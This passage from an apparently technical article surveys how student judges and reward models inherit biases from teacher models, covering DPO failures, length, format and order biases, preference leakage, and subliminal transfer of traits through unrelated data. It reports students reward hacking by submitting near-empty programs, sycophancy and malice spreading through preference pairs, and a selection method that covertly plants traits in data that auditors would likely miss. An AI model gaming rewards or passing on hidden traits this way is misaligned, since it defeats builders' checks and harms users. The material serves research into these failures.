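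The paper reports gains of 5 to 10 points for its small students, but some of its best scores relied on extra help. With a second judge added, the 125-million-parameter student reached 40.7% without any direct reward for correct answers. However, that judge was trained to recognise correct solutions using GSM8K's training problems, so the result still depended on labelled data. Another run reached 44.7% by training on GSM-Plus, a dataset of variations on GSM8K's test questions, so the student had practised on problems very like those in the test.

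Training on the judge's rewards alone can also fail completely, as it did with the other small student, CodeGen-350M, on both the labelled and unlabelled problems. In failed runs, students learned to submit nearly empty programs, which the judge scored above genuine but incorrect attempts (a case of reward hacking). The researchers tried asking for full reasoning and giving no reward to programs under four lines, but these changes sometimes left the student with no rewards at all. Mixing in rewards for correct answers usually kept training stable, and CodeGen then scored 31.0%, compared with 26.9% when it trained on correct answers alone.

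The benefit was smaller for a larger student. A 6.7-billion-parameter Galactica model, nearly as large as its judge, improved from 69.1% to 70.4% on a test of 1,319 questions, which is few enough that the gain could easily be chance.

The method also needs a live judge whose probabilities the builder can read, so archived labels are no use here.

### When good answers are too unlikely

DPO can fail even when every label is right. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* tested it on students, using pairs of answers that larger models had written during their own reinforcement learning. An automatic checker had marked each answer right or wrong, so the pairs contained none of a teacher's errors. A student trained on a teacher's verdicts would face the same difficulty, and some of its labels would also be wrong.

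In the harder of two mathematics experiments, the teacher was Qwen3-8B. The researchers compared SFT on one correct answer per problem with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. They also tried a "warm start" of SFT on 1,495 problems that the teacher had always solved, followed by DPO on 4,965 that it had sometimes solved. The last column shows the result of copying new answers from the finished teacher. The scores are from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

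| Student | Before training | SFT | DPO | Warm start, then DPO | New teacher answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8% | 16.9% | 7.4% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% | 54.1% | 57.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1% | 61.9% | 60.1% | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3% | 42.8% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7% | 78.1% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

DPO fell furthest behind SFT for Gemma and LFM, the two students that gave the chosen answers the lowest probabilities before training. The formula for DPO's loss suggests why. Suppose a student gives a 300-token chosen answer a log-probability of −600, or about 13.5% for a typical token. If training raises this to −580 and lowers the rejected answer's log-probability by 20, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, and the pair has almost no further effect on training. But the typical token's probability has risen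 only to 14.5%, so the student is still very unlikely to write anything like the chosen answer. SFT would keep raising the chosen answer's probability, because its loss depends directly on that probability.

With the other mathematics teacher, a version of Qwen3-4B, the warm start raised Gemma's score from 4.3% with DPO alone to 17.1%. Gemma scored 23.2% when trained to copy new answers from that finished teacher, using up to eight correct answers per problem, and 18.0% when using only one. Most of the gap between 17.1% and 23.2% therefore probably came from the warm start having fewer examples.

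Gemma benefited only from the SFT stage. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, this warm start brought Gemma to 16.7%, and DPO left it at 16.6%. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 42.4% after the warm start to 47.4% after DPO. Preference training seems to help once a student can already write something close to the chosen answers, which may also partly explain why Zephyr did so badly without SFT.

The two-stage method scored 0.4 points lower than copying new answers, averaged over both mathematics teachers and five tests, and a difference that small could be chance. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, it also meant the teacher did not have to generate 58 million tokens of new mathematics answers. The researchers ran each configuration only once, with five students, so they could not determine how unlikely the chosen answers have to be before DPO fails.

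A builder can check for this problem before training by comparing the average log-probability per token that the student gives to the chosen answers with the average it gives to its own. If the chosen answers are far less likely, a short round of SFT before DPO is a precaution that takes little compute. For students that already did well with DPO alone, adding this warm start changed the MATH500 score by at most three points in either direction.

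## Biases the student takes over from the teacher

Suppose a teacher compares many pairs of equally good answers and picks the longer one 65% of the time. A student judge learns this tendency the same way it learns to prefer correct answers, because scoring the longer answer higher reduces the training loss and nothing in the labels marks that as a mistake. Collecting more labels only makes the student learn the preference more precisely. Random mistakes don't teach the student such a preference, because they affect long and short answers equally.

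The student can also become more biased than its teacher. If the teacher's labels favour the longer of two otherwise equal answers 65% of the time, and the student learns to score longer answers slightly higher, the student will pick the longer answer in every such pair.

### Length and format

GPT-4's chosen answers in UltraFeedback average 198 words and its rejected ones 175, according to *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). The gap is wider on AlpacaEval, at 325 words against 239, possibly because GPT-4 gave an overall preference there instead of first rating separate qualities. These figures don't prove a bias, since longer answers may be better. To test for a formatting bias directly, the researchers took answers containing bold text or lists, removed only the formatting, and checked which version a reward model preferred. An unbiased model would prefer each version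 about half the time.

The reward models were trained from the same Llama-3-8B base on UltraFeedback pairs. The last column shows accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, excluding those that formatting might affect.

| Training | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% |
| Only pairs without bold text or lists | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% |
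| All pairs, with a separate score for format | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% |

The preference nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the formatted pairs, so the reward model must have learned most of it from GPT-4's labels. But removing those pairs discarded 57% of the data and made the model less accurate.

Using a separate score for formatting worked better. The reward model gives each answer two scores, which add up to its overall score during training. An extra term in the loss pushes one score to track the number of bold words or list items and the other to be unrelated to that number. After training, the builder keeps only the second score. The builder has to know which feature to remove and be able to count it. Rare features also cause problems. Fewer than 2% of answers contained bold text, and the first version of the method cut accuracy on ordinary chat pairs from 98.3% to 84.2%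 or less. Grouping the pairs with bold text together during training solved most of the problem.

Very few labels can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with data without lists and added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. The rule was easy to learn because the added pairs differed only in format and no other pairs contradicted them.

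A student's preferences don't always match the labels it was trained on. Zephyr's DPO log-ratios can be used to score answers, and by these scores it preferred answers with exclamation marks in 72% of pairs. The paper calls this consistent with UltraFeedback, but exclamation marks were slightly more common in the dataset's rejected answers than in its chosen ones. Zephyr may have picked up this preference before DPO, or from some other feature that tends to occur with exclamation marks.

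*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined how length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect the judgements of four reward models trained on Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. In a sample of the training pairs, the labels favoured an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. When the researchers added jargon to answers and asked people to compare the versions with and without it, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The paper treats the Skywork labels as human, so this is evidence that students exaggerate a teacher's slight tendency, whether the teacher is a human or a model.

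A preference for a feature isn't always an error. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of pairs.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given fault. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the fault, and the new version stayed labelled as rejected. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not favoured these more than people did. Besides paying for the rewriting, a builder therefore needs some human comparisons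 first, to find out which features the student overvalues.

Correcting one bias can leave another untouched or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had debiased. Its preference for bold text had fallen from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84.0%.

Starting with a less biased teacher may be cheaper. Reasoning before giving a verdict made the small Qwen3 judge more accurate. It also made the judge's verdicts on Chat Hard pairs 5 to 12 points more consistent, depending on which bias Jayarao and colleagues tested. The reasoning makes each label more expensive, but the builder pays for the labels only once.

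### A bias that overall accuracy hides

A student judge can be strongly biased towards length and still do well on an ordinary test. Suppose the longer answer is better in 200 of 300 human-labelled pairs, and the student is right on 90% of those and 60% of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is then 80%.

| Pairs | Number | Student is right on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 200 | 180 | 90% |
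| Better answer is shorter | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 300 | 240 | 80% |

A student with no length bias could also score 80%, so overall accuracy doesn't reveal the bias. Counting how often the student picks the longer answer doesn't reveal much either. It does so in 180 + 40 = 220 pairs, or 73%, while the longer answer is better in 67%. The bias becomes obvious only when the builder separates the pairs where the longer answer is better from those where the shorter one is. The bias also matters more when longer answers are less often better. If they were better in only a third of pairs, the same student's accuracy would fall to 70%.

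The check requires no new labels if the builder already has a human-labelled test set. With 500 pairs in the same proportions, the margin of error on the 30-point gap is about eight points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a large bias, but a 10-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The gap may also arise because pairs are harder when the better answer is shorter. Running the teacher and the untrained base model on the same pairs helps to find the cause. If the teacher scores 89% when the better answer is longer and 62% when it is shorter, the student probably inherited the bias. If the teacher scores 86% and 82%, the bias came from the student's base model or its training. The builder can also split the pairs by whether the answers contain lists, whether the teacher wrote them, or any other feature the builder can identify.

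### Answer order

Some models that could serve as teachers have a strong order bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The errors can also strongly favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 794 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second answer in both orders, and only one on which it picked the first in both.

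Whether a student can learn the teacher's order bias depends on whether it receives the answers separately or together. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it has no information about their order. If the builder shuffled the answers before giving them to the teacher, the teacher's order errors are random noise in the reward model's training data. But if one model's answers always came second and the teacher favoured the second answer, the reward model can learn to give that model's writing higher scores. A student judge that receives both answers together can learn the order bias directly.

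However, the evidence from JudgeLM suggests that the student has a bias it did not get from its teacher. Zhu and colleagues measured how often each judge kept its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and which position it favoured when its verdict changed.

| Judge | Kept its verdict | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the teacher | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.1% |
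| 7B student, 3,500 examples | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| The same, with swapped copies added | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 7B student, 100,000 examples | 82.6% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| 33B student, 100,000 examples | 87.9% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer and its students towards the first. The students' bias shrank with more training data and with a larger model, so it probably reflects the weakness of a small judge.

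Adding a swapped copy of each training example, with the teacher's scores swapped to match, requires no new labels but doubles the number of examples. The results vary. *OffsetBias* (2024) found that swapped copies made its student more accurate on every benchmark but not significantly more consistent between orders.

Asking the teacher to judge each pair in both orders shows where its verdict depends on the order, but this doubles the number of requests, and the builder may lose many pairs. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of model judges, describes it as common practice to record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. With a teacher like DeepSeek-V3.1, about half of the pairs would become ties.

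The student's test should also present each pair of answers in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) counts a judge as right only if it picks the better answer both times, so a judge that always chooses the first answer scores zero.

The order in which the prompt lists the possible marks can also affect single scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B chose the first mark listed too often, and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. Averaging over several balanced orders clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, all with strongly biased judges. Each extra order requires another request, so it makes sense to measure the teacher's bias on a small sample before using this method.

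### The teacher's own style

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *LLM See, LLM Do* that students learn to favour a teacher's writing. They trained models on one another's answers, then used them as judges. After training on answers from Mixtral-8x7B, LLaMA2-7B chose answers from Mixtral-based models 2.3 percentage points more often and answers from LLaMA2-based models 3.3 points less often. Training Mixtral on LLaMA2's answers had the opposite effect. The student's base model still influenced its preferences more than the training data did. The paper also reports that training on Mixtral's answers strengthened LLaMA2's preference for longer answers, but its figures imply two different starting values for LLaMA2, so the size of that change is unclear.

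A student model trained on its teacher's judgements can favour the teacher's own answers more than people do. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this teacher preference bias. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 3,400 of GPT-4's verdicts, each with written feedback. When one answer in a pair came from GPT-4, people preferred it 62.8% of the time, while the student chose it 75.3% of the time.

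In another, harder test, GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer in each pair, for example by going off topic or including factual errors. The student, Mistral-7B, was right on only 18.2% of these pairs, down from 32.2% before any training, so learning from GPT-4 had made it worse at this task. In one example, the student praised an answer's vividness and depth but overlooked that it was irrelevant.

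To find out whether the bias came from the verdicts or the feedback, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs. They trained two students only on pairs where both teachers gave the same verdict, so that only the feedback differed. On the hard test, the student with GPT-4's feedback scored 5.0 points lower than the one with GPT-3.5's. When the students were trained on all the pairs, the gap was 8.7 points. This suggests that the feedback caused more than half of the difference and the verdicts caused the rest. But with another training dataset, the gap was 7.3 points on pairs with matching verdicts and 6.1 on all pairs, so the contribution of the verdicts is less certain.

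The paper's remedy, AGDe-Judge, uses a second and cheaper model as an assistant:

1. The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher. The researchers train a small model with DPO on pairs where the two agree, and use its log-ratios to measure how far apart the answers in every pair are. They discard pairs with a small or negative margin, since those labels are more likely to be wrong.
2. The assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers, then rewrites the teacher's feedback with those flaws in view.
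3. The student trains on the remaining verdicts and the rewritten feedback.

The table compares AGDe-Judge with students trained on one model's judgements alone. Accuracy on MT-Bench is agreement with human verdicts.

| Source of the training judgements | Right when GPT-4 wrote the worse answer | Chose GPT-4's answer over another model's | Accuracy on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
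| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as assistant | 39.1% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4, with Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 37.3% | 69.4% | 71.6% |

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, AGDe-Judge removed about half of the student's excess preference for GPT-4's answers. It also more than doubled the student's score on the hard test, to 39.1%, though this is still worse than guessing. Filtering the labels alone raised the score to 27.4%, and rewriting the feedback alone raised it to 33.5%. The corrected student did not start favouring GPT-3.5's answers instead.

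The row for Qwen2.5-7B raises doubts about whether the method is worth its cost, because a student that learned from this small open model alone did almost as well on all three measures as one that also used GPT-4. GPT-4's labels did help on some other tests, such as RewardBench, where the corrected student scored 94.5% and the student taught by Qwen alone scored 91.5%.

The method takes several requests to the assistant for each pair, and its results depend heavily on how strict the filter is. The student scored 39.1% on the hard test with a margin threshold of 5, but 27.7% with a threshold of 0 and 23.9% with 10. The researchers compared the thresholds on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so the gains may be smaller on new data. The teacher doesn't have to answer any new questions, so a builder with archived labels can use a current model as the assistant, provided the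 archive includes the answers.

### Preference leakage

Student policies also pick up their teacher's style, which can distort later evaluations of them. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours models trained on data from itself or from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

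The leakage score measures the relative increase in a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher than the average of the two, 45.95%. The equivalent increase for Gemini and its student is 16.9%, and the mean of the two increases gives a leakage score of 18.4%. The score was 28.7% on the harder Arena-Hard test, so the average across both tests is 23.6%.

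The score depended heavily on how the student had learned:

| What the student received | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The teacher's answers, through SFT | 23.6% |
| The teacher's judgements of the student's own answers, through DPO | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

Copying judgements therefore seems much safer than copying answers in this respect. A likely reason is that SFT trains the student on the teacher's phrasing, while a teacher giving verdicts can only select from what the student already writes. But the comparison covers only one pair of teachers and one student model, and DPO may also have changed the student less overall. If a builder follows the usual recipe of SFT on the teacher's answers and then DPO on its judgements, the leakage from SFT will probably remain.

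Smaller students generally showed more leakage. The leakage score was 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion. Among Qwen3 students it fell from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion, although not steadily. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur most often, such as format. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, leakage between the students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the answers' formatting had a similar effect.

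When asked which answers came from a student model trained on their own data, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for this task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The text therefore contained signs of the teacher, and these apparently influenced the judges' decisions even though the judges could not identify the source.

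Leakage doesn't always occur. The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was −0.1%, perhaps because the two models have similar preferences. The measure also can't show which judge is mistaken, since a teacher and its student may both favour a style that many people like.

The simplest precaution is to test the student with a judge from a different family. Switching to an older or newer model from the same company may not be enough. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was still 8.9%. It fell to 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but those are weaker judges.

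If no unrelated judge is good enough, the builder can try to correct a related one. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer and how often it wrongly rejected it. The error bias is the first rate minus the second. If GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer in 30% of the pairs where people preferred the other one, and wrongly rejected it in 12% of the pairs where people preferred it, the error bias would be 18 points.

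| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
| One fixed correction for all pairs | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar pairs | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy, contextual calibration, made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias for each kind of comparison from similar examples and adjusts the new verdict to correct for it. The builder has to set aside labelled pairs for every kind of question the judge will face, and these can't also be used for testing.

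### Values

A student judge gets some of its values from the labels and others from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, while those based on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships. The base models' token probabilities showed the same difference.

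The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same labelled pairs. The labels changed the students' values. The Gemma student began to score words like "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama student began to favour words about relationships more. But with 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two students stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then students based on Qwen still differed from the other two.

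At Lambert's prices, 100,000 new labels from a model such as GPT-4o would cost less than $1,000, so the builder can afford more data while the teacher is available. That isn't an option if only a small archive of the teacher's labels remains. The builder can instead choose a different base model, which takes little effort before training starts but means repeating the training if the problem appears later.

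Training on a teacher's answers can also change a student's social biases in ways that are hard to predict from the teacher's own bias scores. In one experiment by Shimabucoro and colleagues, LLaMA2-13B was trained on LLaMA2-7B's answers to ordinary prompts, and its score on a test of disability bias rose from 7.7% to 13.9%. In other cases, a student became less biased after training on the answers of a more biased teacher.

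Neither set of experiments tested cultural preferences, such as which country's manners a judge treats as polite. A builder can check for these by showing the teacher, the student and the base model the student was trained from pairs of answers that differ only in the cultural norms they follow. If the student's preferences match the base model's and not the teacher's, replacing the teacher is unlikely to help.

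## Traits carried by labels that show no sign of them

Length, lists and a teacher's style are visible in the answers, so a builder can measure a student's bias towards them. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described how a trait can pass between models through data that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026. In the best-known experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt (standing instructions) saying that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to favour owls. Broadly harmful behaviour passed through numbers in the same way.

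The effect depended on the two models sharing an origin. According to Anthropic's account of the work, numbers from one base model did not reliably change a student built on a different one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a partly trained model).

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activations in a particular direction, and a student fine-tuned on numbers the model writes under that prompt learns nearly the same shift. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference. Other models represent cats with different directions, so they don't learn the same thing from the numbers. Shifting OLMo-3-7B's activations in its own direction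 for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen2.5-7B had written under a prompt for that trait.

All these students learned from text that a teacher wrote, but a judge only chooses between answers, and the student may have written all of them.

### Choosing between a student's own number lists

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choices alone could carry a trait. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student had no special prompt and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge's prompt said it loved a certain animal. The researchers compared each continuation's probability under that prompt with its probability under a neutral one. The continuation that gained most from the animal prompt became the chosen answer, and the one that gained least became the rejected answer.

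They trained one student with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Then they asked both students to pick a favourite from five animals. The table shows the change in preference for the judge's animal relative to a control student, apparently in percentage points.

| Judge's animal | Judge's labels | Swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
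| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

Both students saw the same lists, so the gap comes from the labels. For cats and lions, the gap was larger than the shift from fine-tuning on a cat- or lion-loving teacher's own numbers (6.5 and 1.4 points). For pandas, the gap was close to zero. On 52% of the questions, the student trained on the judge's labels favoured pandas more than the student trained on the swapped labels did, which is about what chance would give.

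Results from the original kind of subliminal learning are uneven too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference passed to the student only if the corresponding internal shift could change the model's stated favourite. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that preferences for related traits also rise, and that a competing trait often gains more than the teacher's own. Cat and lion were both on Magistrali's list of five, so a cat-loving judge may also have raised the student's preference for lions.

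The paper's abstract says that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds of training. It did with SFT on the chosen lists, but with DPO the gap shrank in the second round for all three animals, from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats.

A judge's score for a list mostly reflects things unrelated to the judge's favourite animal. Subtracting a neutral judge's score removes them and leaves almost only the bias, which makes this a much cleaner signal than ordinary labels provide. Ordinary labelling involves no such subtraction, and the teacher's view of quality decides most of the pairs.

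Magistrali and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary labelling, in which they showed the judge two lists, in both orders, and asked which better reflected its "inner preferences". If these verdicts had transmitted the trait, a student trained on them would have favoured the animal more than a student trained on the swapped verdicts did. When only a prompt biased the judge, this happened on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the labels tended to push the student the wrong way. When the judge's weights had also been trained towards the animal, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that written verdicts transmit this kind of trait poorly, even between copies of the same model.

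### Scores in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's hidden trait can also pass to a student trained with GRPO, though the shifts were small.

The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each student's judge was a copy of the same model, with a favourite animal from either a system prompt or fine-tuning. The student wrote eight lists at a time, made up of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the list, but lists that contained the animals' names got the lowest score in their group. The judge never wrote a verdict, so the experiment is closer to on-policy distillation than to a judge marking answers out of 10.

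Training like this changes a student's animal preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite, so the researchers ran it in pairs. Both runs in a pair used the same starting weights and prompts, but the judge might favour elephants in one and tigers in the other. After 80 training steps, they compared how far each student had moved towards "elephant" and away from "tiger".

The experiment covered 48 combinations, or cells, of two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two cells because the student wrote too few valid lists. They established transfer in 17 of the others at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 may be a false alarm. In all 17, the student shifted in the judge's direction, and six of these cells used only numbers. In the remaining 29 cells, the trait may have been absent or too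 weak to detect.

The odds of one animal's name over the other's were typically about 7% higher in one run than in its twin. If the twin gave "elephant" and "tiger" equal chances, the student whose judge favoured elephants would give "elephant" a chance of about 52%. The animals that students named in their answers hardly changed. The researchers sampled answers in 12 cells and found a shift towards the judge's animal in two, by less than one percentage point on their measure. Neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

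To check that the judge's favourite animal was the cause, they took two cells with sloth- and lemur-loving judges and scored every list with both judges. They then gave both runs the average of the two scores, which removed the difference between the judges and kept everything else in the reward.

| Reward | Transfer with invented words | Transfer with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Each run's own judge | +0.073 | +0.089 |
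| Average of both judges | −0.034 | +0.004 |
| Difference between judges doubled | +0.118 | +0.045 |

On this scale, the typical shift described above is 0.035. Averaging removed the transfer in both cells, though the students still changed about as much overall and wrote as many valid lists. The difference between the judges accounted for only a few percent of the variation in the reward, so an auditor looking at the scores as a whole would probably miss it. Doubling the difference did not reliably increase the transfer, but each condition had only eight pairs of runs.

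### Four stages between the judge and the answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and a trait can be lost at any of them:

1. **Emission.** Judges with different favourites must score the same lists differently, and by more than two judges with the same favourite do. This was so in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal was associated with a slight preference for larger or smaller values, which had nothing to do with the animal's real size.
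2. **Absorption.** The lists that the judge favours must be ones that pull this particular student towards the animal. Making a list more probable changes the student's weights, which may happen to make "elephant" slightly more or less probable too. Whether it does depends on the student as much as on the judge.
3. **Transfer.** The small pushes must add up over training. The student keeps changing and writing different lists, so a push can appear, fade or reverse along the way.
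4. **Behaviour.** The shift must reach the word that the student would actually say. In one cell, the student moved about twice as far towards sloths as another did towards warblers, but its choices did not change. The shift had missed the capitalised singular "Sloth", the form that a direct answer uses.

The labels may carry something cruder than a preference, since the judge's scores seem to depend mainly on which animal its prompt mentions. When the researchers changed the prompt from "You love" an animal to "You hate" it, students still moved towards the animal in three of six cells, compared with five of six under the original prompt.

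The researchers then tested manners instead of animals. One judge's prompt said it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and its twin's prompt said it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Of 12 cells, each with 40 pairs of runs, seven showed transfer at some point in training and six at the end. In four of those six, the student moved towards the judge's manner, and in the other two it moved away. In the clearest case, a Qwen student became more likely to describe itself as harsh after training with a judge whose prompt said it loved being harsh.

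Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard GRPO, and it shows that the effect isn't limited to animals. But the tests measured how students described their own manner, not whether they were rude to users. The choices implied by their answers moved by at most one percentage point, and a builder could not rely on the direction in which a trait would move.

### Judges that are not copies of the student

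In the experiments so far, the judge was a copy of the student. Kim and Choi changed only the judge, which brought the test closer to the situation of a builder who copies a larger teacher's judgements.

None of the 46 cells that paired a Llama student with a Qwen judge of similar size, or a Qwen student with a Llama judge, showed established transfer. The researchers also took eight cells in which transfer had worked and trained the student again, once with each of two larger judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. None of these 16 combinations showed established transfer. Half of them paired a student with a larger judge from its own family, so belonging to the same family is not enough for transfer.

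The new judges' favourite animals still affected their scores, but on different lists. When another model scored the same lists as the student's own judge, the animal-related parts of their scores had a correlation of at most 0.12. The trait was lost when the student learned from the scores, because the lists these judges favoured did not consistently pull the student towards the animal.

The comparisons between judges could have missed a small effect, because they used eight pairs of runs per cell, while every established result in the main experiment was based on at least 16. When the researchers pooled all the cells, however, a same-model judge had a clearly larger effect than a judge from the other family.

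### Ordinary text can carry traits between families

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced logit-linear selection, a method of choosing pairs from an existing preference dataset in ordinary language so that a student trained on them acquires a chosen trait, even though the pairs look unrelated to it. In one demonstration, students began to reply in Spanish after training on pairs that contained no Spanish. This works because almost any pair very slightly favours or disfavours a given trait, and the effects of thousands of pairs that favour it add up.

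The selected data also strengthens the trait in students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used a model with 1 billion parameters to select 25,000 pairs from a public collection of 740,000. One selection favoured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and another favoured malice. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the trait more than DPO on a random subset did, both in the selecting model and in four unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

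The difference from Kim and Choi's results is probably due mostly to the kind of text. A link between a list of numbers and an elephant arises by chance from one model's weights, whereas different models represent the meanings of sentences in similar ways, so a slight leaning in one model is often a slight leaning in another. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* likewise reports passing positive feelings about New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking text. Hu and colleagues also kept only about 3% of the pairs, and this selection makes the signal far stronger.

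Traits can pass between model families without anyone intending it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data. In about half of the preference pairs used to train it, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The researchers asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, told it that it was wrong, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

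| Preference training given to OLMo-3-7B | Gave way to the user |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The full dataset | 32% |
| Only pairs with Qwen3-32B's answer chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's rejected | 35% |
| The same kind of pairs, with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The data contained no examples of a model giving way like this, and the chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. But Qwen3-32B gives way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student evidently learned to resemble the larger model. Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the student gave way. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs of answers made little difference, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

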